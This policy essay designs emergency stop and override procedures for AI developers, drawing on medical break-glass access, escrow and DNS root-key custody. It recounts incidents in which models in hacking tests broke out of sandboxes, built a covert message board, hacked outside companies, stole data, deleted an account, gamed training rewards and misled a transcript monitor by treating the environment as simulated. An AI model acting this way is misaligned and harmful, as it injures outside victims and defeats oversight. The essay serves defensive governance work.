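The trigger should change because the safe default is different. A doctor who is unsure whether an unconscious patient is in danger should usually open the patient's record, but an engineer who is unsure whether a model is causing harm should usually stop it. OpenAI did the opposite in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about models taking a hacking test. Responders found that the models were using an internal service as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. Two weeks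 later, models taking the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI now expects the teams it pages to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the responders knew the activity was real, so this rule would probably have led to a pause. For actions other than stopping, the requester should have to cite evidence that a second person can check, such as a numbered alert or a list of failed logins. A reason like "urgency", as in the hospital log from Porto, is of little use to a reviewer.

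Doctors authorise their own overrides. At an AI developer, staff should be able to do this only to stop a model, because changing or copying one can do lasting harm to people outside the company. The staff on call need the power to stop a model without asking the team running the experiment, which has the most to lose from a stop. OpenAI now lets the responders it pages end an experiment themselves.

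Government officials may also gain the power to order developers to stop a model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it.

The scope needs altering too. A hospital limits an override to certain records, whereas a developer would have to limit it to certain actions.

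A time limit works well for permission to inspect or change a model, because the software can withdraw the permission after, say, two hours. It does not work for copying, because whoever has the copy keeps it. A time limit on a stop would be dangerous, since a harmful model would start again when the time ran out. A stop should last until two people approve a restart, including at least one who did not order the stop. OpenAI's July incident shows why a restart needs this care. On 5 July, the company found that its models had taken control of the internal service, so it took the service offline and revoked the models' credentials. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day the models had reached the internet again.

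There is no patient to tell, so the alert should go to an independent reviewer and to everyone else who can approve an override, so that they would notice one they didn't know about. The reviewer should also receive reports of strange behaviour that didn't lead to an override. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams had seen a model using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know the board existed.

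Hospitals review overrides after they happen. An AI developer should also review every alarm after which somebody chose not to stop a model, because OpenAI's mistake in June was a decision not to act. Serious alarms should be rare enough to make this possible.

The review should also have a second, slower stage. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models' break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on their statements about their beliefs. It has given METR, the evaluation organisation, at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. A reviewer of an emergency override would need similar access, since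 the log alone rarely shows whether the override was justified.

The threat of dismissal may deter a receptionist from looking at records out of curiosity, but sanctions fail to deter someone from copying a frontier model, because the stolen model could be worth far more to a thief than a job. Harsh sanctions for stopping a model would make engineers hesitate, much as some Norwegian clinicians avoided information they needed because the log could be used to trace them. The developer should punish people who invent an emergency or hide an override, but not an engineer who stops a model in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

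### Matching emergencies to controls

Muslim and Grégoire use a relevance map to link a patient's condition to the parts of her record that a doctor may open. A similar map can link each emergency at an AI developer to the privileged actions it unlocks. Each link also needs to include the number of people who must approve the action, because some actions should require more approvers than others.

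The table assumes a pool of five approvers. A dash means the emergency grants no extra access and the normal rules apply. "Blocked" means nobody may take the action during the emergency, even with normal permission.

| Emergency | Stop | Restore access | Inspect | Change | Copy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected weight theft | Any 1 | Any 3 | Any 2 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deployed model causing harm | Any 1 | – | Any 2 | Any 3 | – |
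| Administrators locked out | Any 1 | Any 2 | – | – | – |
| Corrupted update | Any 1 | – | Any 2 | Any 3 | – |

Two emergencies may happen at once. In the medical map, a second emergency can only open more of the record. Here it can make the rules stricter. Let S_em be the set of current emergencies, E the set of links in the table, and k(s, a) the number of approvals that emergency s requires for action a, with "blocked" counting as infinite. The number required is then

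k(a) = max { k(s, a) : s ∈ S_em and (s, a) ∈ E }.

Two approvers can let a locked-out administrator back in, but three are needed if anyone suspects a theft, because the person asking for new credentials could be the thief. An attacker could falsely report a theft to slow down the real administrators, but the delay would last only as long as it takes to reach a third approver.

In a suspected theft, stopping means closing the routes out of the storage that holds the weights and suspending everyone's permission to read them. Customers could keep using the model if it ran on separate machines that the thief had not reached. The map blocks changes because an accomplice could use one to destroy evidence. OpenAI also restricted access to weights after the Hugging Face incident, although its emergency was not a theft. According to Fortune (2026), the company "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted"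 the main model involved from research access.

If a deployed model is causing harm, the person on call should shut down only as much as is needed to stop the harm. The two people who approve an inspection would need a separate permission to read users' conversations. In a lockout, the two approvers would open a sealed account that can repair the login and approval services but cannot access the model's weights.

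After a corrupted update, the only change allowed under emergency access should be a return to an earlier version that the developer's records show is intact. New training would have to follow the normal rules. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026, though not in an emergency. Its Mythos Preview model had begun to game its training rewards, so Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the model learned to do so. Restoring an earlier version this way is possible only if someone saved it and nobody has tampered with it since.

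### Why one person may stop a model but not change it

Stopping a model is urgent and usually reversible, so waiting for a second opinion would often do more harm than a mistaken stop. If each of five people on call independently has a 50% chance of answering within ten minutes at night, at least one answers 97% of the time, but at least three answer only half the time. OpenAI is building software that ends a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond, which would handle most of the 3% of cases in which nobody answers.

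The stop also makes it safe to take later decisions slowly. Once the model is offline, three approvers can take until morning to decide whether to restore an earlier version. The closest medical equivalent is Romel and colleagues' rule that two named doctors must request access together. But those doctors need the record at once, so the delay from requiring three people would harm patients much more than it would harm a developer whose model has already stopped.

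A single corrupt or blackmailed employee could misuse the power to stop a model, for example by taking a service offline during a customer's busiest hour or shutting down a model that a hospital relied on. The log would record who did it, and two other people could approve a restart. This risk is serious, but much smaller than the risk of letting the same employee alter the model without anyone's agreement.

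The procedure would not allow anyone to copy a model's weights in any of the four emergencies. After a theft, during a lockout or when a model is causing harm, the developer needs fewer copies or no new ones. The best case for an exception is a fire or flood that threatens the only copy of a model that people depend on for something vital. A developer can avoid that situation by keeping an encrypted backup at a second site, which the storage system updates without giving any person the weights. Without such a backup, I would require approval from at least four of the five approvers and allow the copy to go only to storage the developer had prepared in advance. No single person would have standing access, whereas the government entity does in Rodrigues and colleagues' design for medical records.

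### Keeping the emergency route away from AI agents

Some companies now let AI agents change their cloud systems, for instance by opening a port in a firewall. If those agents could access the emergency credentials, they could use the override to bypass every other control.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. In its design, agents hold no credentials that would let them change a live system. An agent proposes a change, and a separate system checks the proposal and signs a certificate. A program called the broker then checks that the certificate is still valid, that it matches the request and that conditions have not changed too much since the proposal was checked. If so, the broker issues a credential that covers only that change and expires after at most 15 minutes.

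Human operators have their own emergency path. An authorised operator signs an override request, and the broker carries it out if the signature is valid and a separate emergency policy allows the change. Every override triggers an alert and leaves a permanent entry in the log.

He and Yu sketch a proof that an untrusted agent cannot change a live system without a valid certificate for that change. The theorem assumes that agents cannot reach emergency credentials, and it does not cover human overrides. It therefore offers no protection against an operator who declares a false emergency, although He and Yu say their design must not rule out malicious overrides by administrators. In their tests, the broker blocked all 9,000 faulty or unauthorised requests, 1,000 of each of nine kinds, but none of the tests involved a human override.

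The human path also runs through the broker, so it would probably fail if the broker did. He and Yu acknowledge that an outage would block all changes by agents. A developer using this design would still need the sealed repair account, which would have to work without the broker.

The broker has a counter that would suit a one-person stop very well. An operator can raise it to cancel every outstanding certificate, and in tests the broker began rejecting all of them within 5.2 seconds. A credential the broker had already issued might still work for up to 15 minutes, though only for the change it covered, so in an emergency the operator would also need to cut the agent's connection.

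### Testing the procedure on the Claude incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published its assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model had to get secret information from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted an account.

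Stopping the runs would have helped. Each took roughly 10 to 34 hours, so one engineer would have had time to end it. Nobody needed to change or copy a model, and an inspection could have waited.

The incidents also show a gap in the table. The models were being tested and had not yet been deployed, so a strict reader might conclude that no emergency applied. The second row should cover any running model that may be causing harm, including one in a test. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, because its duty to report serious events applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

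Nobody who could have stopped the runs knew there was a reason to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, knew about the open connection. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic began to review its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It evidently already had the authority and the means to stop them but lacked an alarm, and a break-glass procedure without one would have made no difference.

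Anthropic found the incidents after long delays. The three it found in July dated back as far as April. It didn't find the fourth, from January, until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

In that fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could not complete the exercise. It tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. Over the rest of the run, it tried to give up seven more times, but it also reached another organisation's machine and took control of it. A failed abort command should have ended the run and paged an engineer.

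Anthropic later replayed part of another incident after telling the model that it could end the task if the test environment was broken. The model ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its original target was offline. Giving the model a working way to end the task might therefore have prevented more harm than any human override. But the replay covered only one of the four models, and Mythos 5 was much more persistent.

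Even with an alarm, a person might have been too slow. The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely had about 2,074 actions. The model found the real company at action 1,816, began to download its users' email addresses at 1,841 and deleted an account at 1,911. If the actions were evenly spaced over 10 to 34 hours, the download began 7 to 25 minutes after the model found the company, and the deletion came 27 to 93 minutes after. These figures are rough because some actions take much longer than others. But a team that used the full 30 minutes OpenAI allows would have been too late to protect the email addresses and might have been too late to prevent the account's deletion.

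The first stop should therefore be automatic. Anthropic has since built software that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that this kind of monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because Anthropic built it with those incidents in mind.

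Another of Anthropic's new monitors shows how an alarm can fail. The monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A trigger for emergency action should not depend on the model's own account of what it is doing.

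An override could not have undone all of the harm. The malicious package was available for up to an hour, until PyPI's automatic security checks took it down without any help from Anthropic. It ran on 15 real systems, and stopping Mythos 5 would not have removed it from them, restored the deleted account or made anyone's personal data private again. The victims had to change their stolen credentials, which they could do only once they knew about the theft. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The procedure should require the developer to warn outsiders as soon as it has good reason to think they are affected, even if it doesn't yet understand what happened.

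### A new way in for attackers

Designers of medical systems have recognised that an emergency route gives attackers a new target. *Empower Healthcare through a Self-Sovereign Identity Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a trusted service that helps a doctor reach an unconscious patient's data. The service could fake an emergency to obtain the part of the key it lacks, so the design records every emergency in a separate security log. In *Self-Sovereign Identity for Consented and Content-Based Access to Medical Records using Blockchain*, a hospital's emergency server satisfies the access policy of every record, so anyone who took over that server could open them all.

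At an AI developer, the attacker could also be a model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models read 956 secrets stored on the company's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An emergency password stored on the same systems could easily have been among them.

Approvers should therefore keep their emergency credentials on physical devices that work only when a person touches them, and no networked system should hold a copy. Each action should have its own credential, so that a thief who stole one approver's stop key could cause an outage, but the key wouldn't help them get the weights. This doesn't remove the risk, since a thief could deceive or threaten three approvers. But a developer without a planned emergency procedure would probably improvise one, with fewer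 checks and less time to think about them.

### The cost of false alarms

A person should stop a model when the expected harm of letting it run exceeds the loss from stopping it. If p is the probability that the problem is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent and C the loss that stopping would cause, the condition is p × H > C, or p > C/H.

Suppose stopping a test wastes $10,000 of computing, and a real break-in would do $10 million of damage. The engineer should then stop the test if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.1%. If stopping a whole public service costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, the chance has to exceed 20%. These invented figures show why a developer can stop a test on much weaker evidence than it would need to stop a service, and why partial stops are so valuable.

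An alarm that is right once in a thousand times may justify ending a test, but people will soon stop taking it seriously. In Anthropic's wider search for incidents, the first scan covered roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access. No team could have responded if each flag had paged someone. A second scan, in which Claude read the flagged transcripts, found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious.

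A developer can't solve this by reusing the filters that protect its public products. Anthropic's filters for hacking requests would have blocked the three incidents it tested them on, but they reacted to the opening instructions of each exercise, so they would also have blocked legitimate hacking tests. Anthropic therefore leaves them out of such tests.

People also make mistakes in the other direction. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Stopping small, restartable tests automatically would reduce the burden on reviewers, and the developer could page people only when stopping would be disruptive or when the software had already blocked something serious. Even then, a justified pause can seriously disrupt work. After its incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier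 training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

### Practising before the emergency

The best argument for rehearsal is the abort command that Anthropic provided for the exercise, which failed eight times when the model tried to use it. A test at the start of the run would probably have revealed the fault.

Anthropic now asks its partners to check that the test environment is sealed before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Partners should test the emergency stop in the same way, by starting a harmless run, ending it and confirming that nothing is still running. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by model, task or type of work. It should try them when there is no emergency, because a tool that stops nine out of ten runs could leave the dangerous one running.

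Rehearsing a stop on a public service is harder because customers would notice. The developer could practise on a small share of its traffic and warn the affected customers beforehand. It can rehearse returning to an earlier version on a private copy of the service, inside the storage that already protects the weights. The log should mark each drill, and the reviewer should check that nobody used the drill to hide a real override.

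The approvers need practice too. A developer could page all five at three in the morning, without warning, and ask them to approve a harmless change. If only two answered, the developer could not rely on getting three approvals in an emergency, and it could recruit more approvers or pay some of them to be on call.

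## Who could be the trusted party for an AI system?

If the developer employed all five approvers, they would report to the same chief executive, who might order them to approve something improper or discourage them from stopping a profitable model. An outside party would be freer to refuse, but it would also have to do the rest of the job well.

A trusted party whose job includes stopping a model has to respond within minutes at any hour. It needs enough technical skill to tell a real emergency from a false one and to act without making things worse. It has to be independent of the developer, which could otherwise block an intervention or arrange an improper one. It must also withstand pressure from anyone else who wants the model, such as a government or a criminal. If it misuses its powers, somebody should be able to punish it or make it pay compensation.

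The table gives a rough judgement of four candidates.

| Candidate | Available at any hour | Technical skill | Independent of the developer | Resists pressure | Liable for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's security staff | Yes | High | No | Weak against their own managers | Yes, but mainly to the developer |
| Government body | If it pays for duty staff | Varies | Yes | Weak against political leaders | Often hard to sue |
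| Independent escrow agent | At a price | Good at storage, not at judging emergencies | Partly, since the developer may be paying | Weak against its own government | By contract, up to a limit |
| Group that must act together | Poor within minutes | Mixed | Yes, if its members are outsiders | Strong, if they live in several countries | Hard to assign |

The developer's security staff are the natural choice for stopping a model, because they know the system and are already on call. But their employer loses money when a model is stopped. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders knew that an alarm was genuine but still let a hacking test continue. An outsider with the same information, who would lose nothing by stopping the test, might have decided differently.

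### What the US government did in June 2026

The best evidence on state power comes from the Commerce Department's action against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and the government learned of their report.

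The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

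The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until after 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after the first letter. Anthropic restored access the next day.

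The government did not publish the first letter when it issued it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted at the time. Mayer Brown identifies two stated grounds. One was a 2018 law that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a hostile country's military intelligence service.

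Both grounds were legally doubtful. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's authority.

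The technical case also looks weak, although most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the matter. In one instance, Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests than before.

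### What direct access would have added

The government's order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to its models. Anthropic's own staff turned the models off, and the government never touched the company's systems. As Mayer Brown describes the order, it would not have stopped American employees from using the models internally.

A government stop switch would have saved a few hours at most. It would have been no more precise, since officials would have had the same trouble telling foreigners from Americans. Officials also didn't need special access to inspect the alleged flaw, because the technique worked through prompts and anyone with an account could have tried it while Fable 5 was on sale.

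Copying the weights would have given the government far more than the order did. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An intelligence agency could have used a copy for its own operations long after the emergency, without the developer's safeguards or knowledge. Having a copy would not have helped with the problem the government had raised.

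The June events show that an order gives other people a chance to object. Anthropic published its disagreement the same day, and its customer had a directive to challenge in court. Officials with their own switch could have turned the models off without explaining themselves to anyone at the company. Because Anthropic obeyed an order it considered mistaken, the events do not show how much direct access would help against a developer that refused an order or could not carry it out.

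### How well a government body would do the job

The department acted late on a Friday and got a result within hours, so availability is not the main difficulty. Skill is not the main difficulty either, because the department has its own testing centre, CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But this skill helps only if officials use it before they act. Running the Amazon prompts on a few older models beforehand would have shown how unusual Fable 5's answers were.

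Political independence is a much bigger problem. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect that the government was singling the company out. Fortune (2026) reported that during the talks, US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. But when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a much broader aim than fixing a flaw in a filter. He wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

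The order also hurt people the government had no reason to fear. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that security staff at international partners lost access to the models. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could turn it off. They would presumably hesitate more if the government held a permanent switch.

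Published rules would reduce these problems. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts two kinds of state access to AI models. The EU's powers to evaluate models are set out in a public statute. An American executive order of 2 June instead provides for voluntary previews before release, and the threshold that determines which models it covers is classified. RUSI accepts that state access can be legitimate and objects mainly to secret criteria.

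Those criteria stayed hidden for months. The administration reportedly finished its framework for the previews in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, or whether it prevented developers from sharing a model with other governments.

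A government body could reasonably have the power to order a stop, under a published law and with a quick appeal to a court that could reverse the order. The case for giving it a key to the weights is much weaker, because a court can't retrieve the weights once someone has copied them.

### Could an escrow agent hold the weights?

Businesses have long used escrow to protect themselves in case a software supplier fails. The supplier deposits its source code (the human-readable instructions from which it builds the program) with an independent agent. A contract between supplier, customer and agent sets the release conditions. Typically, the agent releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt, stops trading or stops maintaining the software.

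The customer first sends the agent a claim that one of these conditions has occurred. The agent notifies the supplier, which usually has a fixed period to object. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until the two sides settle or an arbitrator or court decides. This can take weeks, but the customer can usually keep running its existing copy of the program meanwhile.

Customers of a closed AI model have no copy of it, so they lose the service as soon as the developer's servers stop. To restore it, somebody would need suitable chips, the software that runs the model and the filters that screen requests, as well as the weights. Some escrow agents offer a service for cloud software that covers the accounts and settings needed to run it, which is closer to what a model would require.

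Releasing weights to customers, as is usual, would be a mistake because each customer would get a copy that nobody could take back. The contract could instead name in advance one successor company, with security as good as the developer's, to run the model for everyone. Release would make sense if the developer collapsed or lost all its own copies while people depended on the model for something vital, but not if the model was causing harm.

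An agent would also have to keep the deposit current, because last year's model might be of little use, and it would need to know that the deposit worked. The developer could demonstrate this by restoring the encrypted copy inside its own secure storage while the agent's engineers watched. It could then give the agent a digital fingerprint of the file to compare with the deposit.

Escrow agents are weaker on the other demands. They know how to store things and follow a contract, but a contract can't easily define a dangerous model in terms a clerk on night duty could check. Escrow contracts usually cap the agent's liability, probably far below the harm a thief could do with a stolen model. The agent's government could order it to hand over the deposit. An agent may also be reluctant to upset a developer that is its main client.

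Any outside holder also gives thieves another way in. Hurel and colleagues list credential compromise among the risks of giving outside evaluators access to models, and recommend granting the least access the work requires. An escrow agent would then hold an encrypted file without the key. A separate group could hold the key, so a thief would have to steal from both.

### The volunteers who guard the internet's root key

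A group of volunteers has served as a trusted party for the domain name system since 2010. The system translates names that people can remember into the numeric addresses that computers use, and a master key, called the root key, lets computers check that the translations are genuine. The volunteers help IANA, part of the internet coordinating body ICANN, manage the key.

Specialised hardware at two guarded American sites holds the root key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), each site has seven "cryptographic officers", and any three of them can activate the hardware. For disaster recovery, seven other people, the recovery key share holders, each have a smart card containing one share of the key that protects the backups. Any five of them can rebuild that key. None of these 21 people may be affiliated with ICANN, its operating company or Verisign, another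 company involved in managing the root. They serve without pay, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*.

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists two current share holders from the United States and one each from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. No single country has the five holders needed to rebuild the key, or the three who could block a recovery by refusing.

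With the earlier illustrative figures (each holder 90% reachable and 5% corrupt), a five-of-seven group could use the key in 97.4% of emergencies, compared with 99.1% for a three-of-five group. But the chance that an attacker controlled enough holders to use the key would fall from 0.12% to 0.0006%, a factor of about 190. That is a good trade-off for a key that is rarely needed.

The arrangement is weaker on rehearsal. Officers practise regularly, since they activate the key to sign new records at one or two ceremonies a year. Share holders need only prove each year that they still have their cards and travel every five years to have them tested or updated, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*. An official told ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) that staff did not regularly exercise the share holders' equipment, so the five-yearly test may be an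 improvement. As IANA describes it, the test checks the cards but does not require five people to meet and rebuild the key.

The group is also slow. IANA expects an emergency ceremony to take place 48 to 72 hours after it is announced, since the volunteers have to fly in. By then, a model that was attacking other companies could have finished its attack. The delay would be tolerable for restoring a lost model from an encrypted backup, if users could manage without the model for three days.

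### When the volunteers could not travel

In 2020, a faulty safe delayed one ICANN ceremony, and the pandemic then threatened the next, The Register (2020) reported. ICANN had chosen volunteers from around the world to reduce risk, but closed borders could keep most of them away at once.

The operator considered using three officers' credentials without the officers present. The credentials are kept in deposit boxes at the sites, and the officers carry the keys. Staff could ask the officers to send their keys or could drill the boxes open. One engineer objected that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020), warning that there might be no choice. Four officers sent in their keys, and staff stood in for them at the April ceremony, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing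 key ceremony* (2020).

An operator willing to drill open its own boxes could use the cards without the officers' agreement. The PIN would not stop it, because the published policy gives every card the same one, 11223344. A government that seized one of the sites could presumably do the same. The officers still make secret misuse difficult. The recovery cards are better protected, because the share holders keep them far from the sites.

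An AI developer that wanted a group to have a real veto should therefore give its members the secret shares, not keys to a cupboard in its own building where the shares are kept. Even then, the group would control only the encrypted backup. Serving customers requires usable weights on servers, and whoever controls those servers can use the weights without asking the group. Shared custody could therefore protect the backup very well without doing much to restrain the developer.

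### Two opposite fears

Some people mainly fear a developer that can't or won't stop its own system. Their concern is strongest when the company's judgement or control has already failed, because a safeguard that relies on the company will then fail too. The company has its own reasons to keep a model running, and its tools may not work, as when the abort command failed in one of Anthropic's exercises.

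Others fear that a state or an insider will declare an emergency to gain a powerful model. Their best argument is that whoever declares the emergency may also benefit from it, and that a later review can't undo the copying of a model. The events of June 2026 give them some support. A government acted on undisclosed evidence, and the first users to regain access to Mythos 5 were American organisations that it had approved. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models, though it had already worked with them on testing for nearly two years.

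Neither fear is publicly known to have fully come true. OpenAI's responders failed to stop a test, but they did not defy an outside order. The American government restricted two models but is not known to have taken their weights. Both sides are extrapolating from real events that partly match their fears.

Most safeguards deal with one fear and do little about the other.

| Safeguard | Developer that can't or won't stop | State or insider who wants the model |
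|---|---|---|
| Regular drills of the stop control | Helps if it can't | No effect |
| Legal duty to obey a stop order | Helps if it won't | Gives a state leverage |
| Outside control that can only stop | Helps with both | Provides no copy, but gives its holder leverage |
| Published criteria and a quick court appeal | Little effect | Exposes a false emergency |
| Outside approvers in several countries for using the backup | No effect | Strong protection for the backup |
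| Ban on emergency copying | No effect | Strong, if the systems enforce it |
| Alerts to an outside reviewer | Reveals ignored alarms | Reveals misuse by insiders |

The two sides could agree on most of this list, because stopping a model does not require a copy of it. They disagree mainly about a stop control held by outsiders. It is the only safeguard in the table that works both when a developer is unwilling to stop a model and when the developer's own tools have failed, but it would also let outsiders turn off a service that hundreds of millions of people use.

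The power to stop the model could be given to five outside duty officers, any two of whom could use it together. If each has a 50% chance of answering within ten minutes at night, the chance that at least two answer is 81%. If each has a 5% chance of being corrupted, the figure used earlier, the chance that an attacker controls at least two is 2.3%. That would be far too high for access to weights but may be acceptable for a control that can cause only an outage. The developer's staff could still stop the model on their own, so the outsiders would need to act only if the staff had failed to.

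The control would have to work wherever the model runs. Customers could reach Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own products, so a switch at Anthropic's offices might not be enough. The control would also have to work without the developer's help, since a company determined to keep a model running could disable a switch it had built. As a last resort, a government could order the data centres to cut the power, which would not require a key.

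An outage can still do a lot of harm, and the threat of one gives a government bargaining power. Only weeks before the June order, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, so it had strong reasons to settle quickly, whatever it thought of the evidence. The law could therefore require officials to give the company their technical evidence with the order and to defend it before a judge within a few days. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.
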